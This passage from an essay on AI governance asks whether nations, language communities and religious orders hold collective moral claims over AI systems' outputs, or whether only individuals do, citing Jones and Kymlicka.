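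A national constitution is harder to classify. Danes would take part in drafting it as individuals, but it would also apply to Danes born after its adoption, and no citizen could opt out individually. This suggests that the nation holds the claim as a body. An individualist can reply that Danes already share courts, schools and taxes, and that a common text gives each of them a say over the AI systems those institutions use.

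Either explanation is a problem for a government that wants to recognize claims only at the national level. If Denmark has a claim because it is a people with its own institutions, Greenland has a similar one. If the claim belongs to the individuals who must live with the model's answers, those who bear most of the burden of a rule have a case for more say over it. This is the individualist argument for giving the 20,000 speakers more say.

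The perfect-poll test can go wrong when applied to advisers from religious traditions. A theologian would still have been useful to Anthropic after a perfect poll of the world's Christians, because she can explain what a doctrine means and how it developed, while a poll measures what believers want. Without her, Anthropic would have lacked knowledge, but the test reveals a claim only when what is missing is permission.

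A religious body can hold claims as a group. Jones argues that a right to perform a shared act of worship makes sense only as a group right, because no worshipper performs the whole act alone. A monastic order that keeps one of its rites private might claim that a chatbot should not describe the rite to strangers, and only a delegate of the order could waive that claim.

### The best replies on each side

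An individualist can accept every answer in the table and deny that those answers show who holds a moral claim. A company outlasts its shareholders and owns things that no single shareholder can give away. The law gives it these powers because they are useful to people, and hardly anyone thinks that a company's existence matters for its own sake. Te Hiku's guardianship or a council's veto could be the same kind of device. This view also takes dissenters into account. Critics of group rights fear that if only the group has standing on a subject, nobody will have to consider its members' separate wishes at all.

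Defenders of collective claims can answer that if the council's veto is only a means of serving the speakers, a developer could replace it with a better one. Suppose the developer replaced it with a system that predicted each speaker's wishes about the stories more accurately than the council could report them. Many speakers would think the developer had wronged them, even if they liked the resulting rule.

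The individualist could explain the speakers' complaint by saying that each of them has a right to take part in governing their community, but they can do so only if the community governs itself. Jones adds that a people determining its own future is more than many individuals each determining their own. The individual right therefore seems to depend on a collective one.

That last step is open to doubt, because a right can depend on an institution that has no claims. A defendant's right to trial by jury requires a jury, but nobody concludes that the jury has a right to exist. The individualist still has to explain why a speaker should have a right to govern this community in particular, when she already has a national vote. Kymlicka would answer that she depends on this culture for her choices in a way that other citizens do not.

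The two sides can therefore agree on nearly every arrangement in the table, including a veto. They would disagree if every speaker separately told the developer that she did not mind the retelling but the council still refused. An individualist would let the developer go ahead, but someone who thinks the community holds the claim as a body would tell the developer to wait until the council agreed. No organiser in the table has said which it would do.
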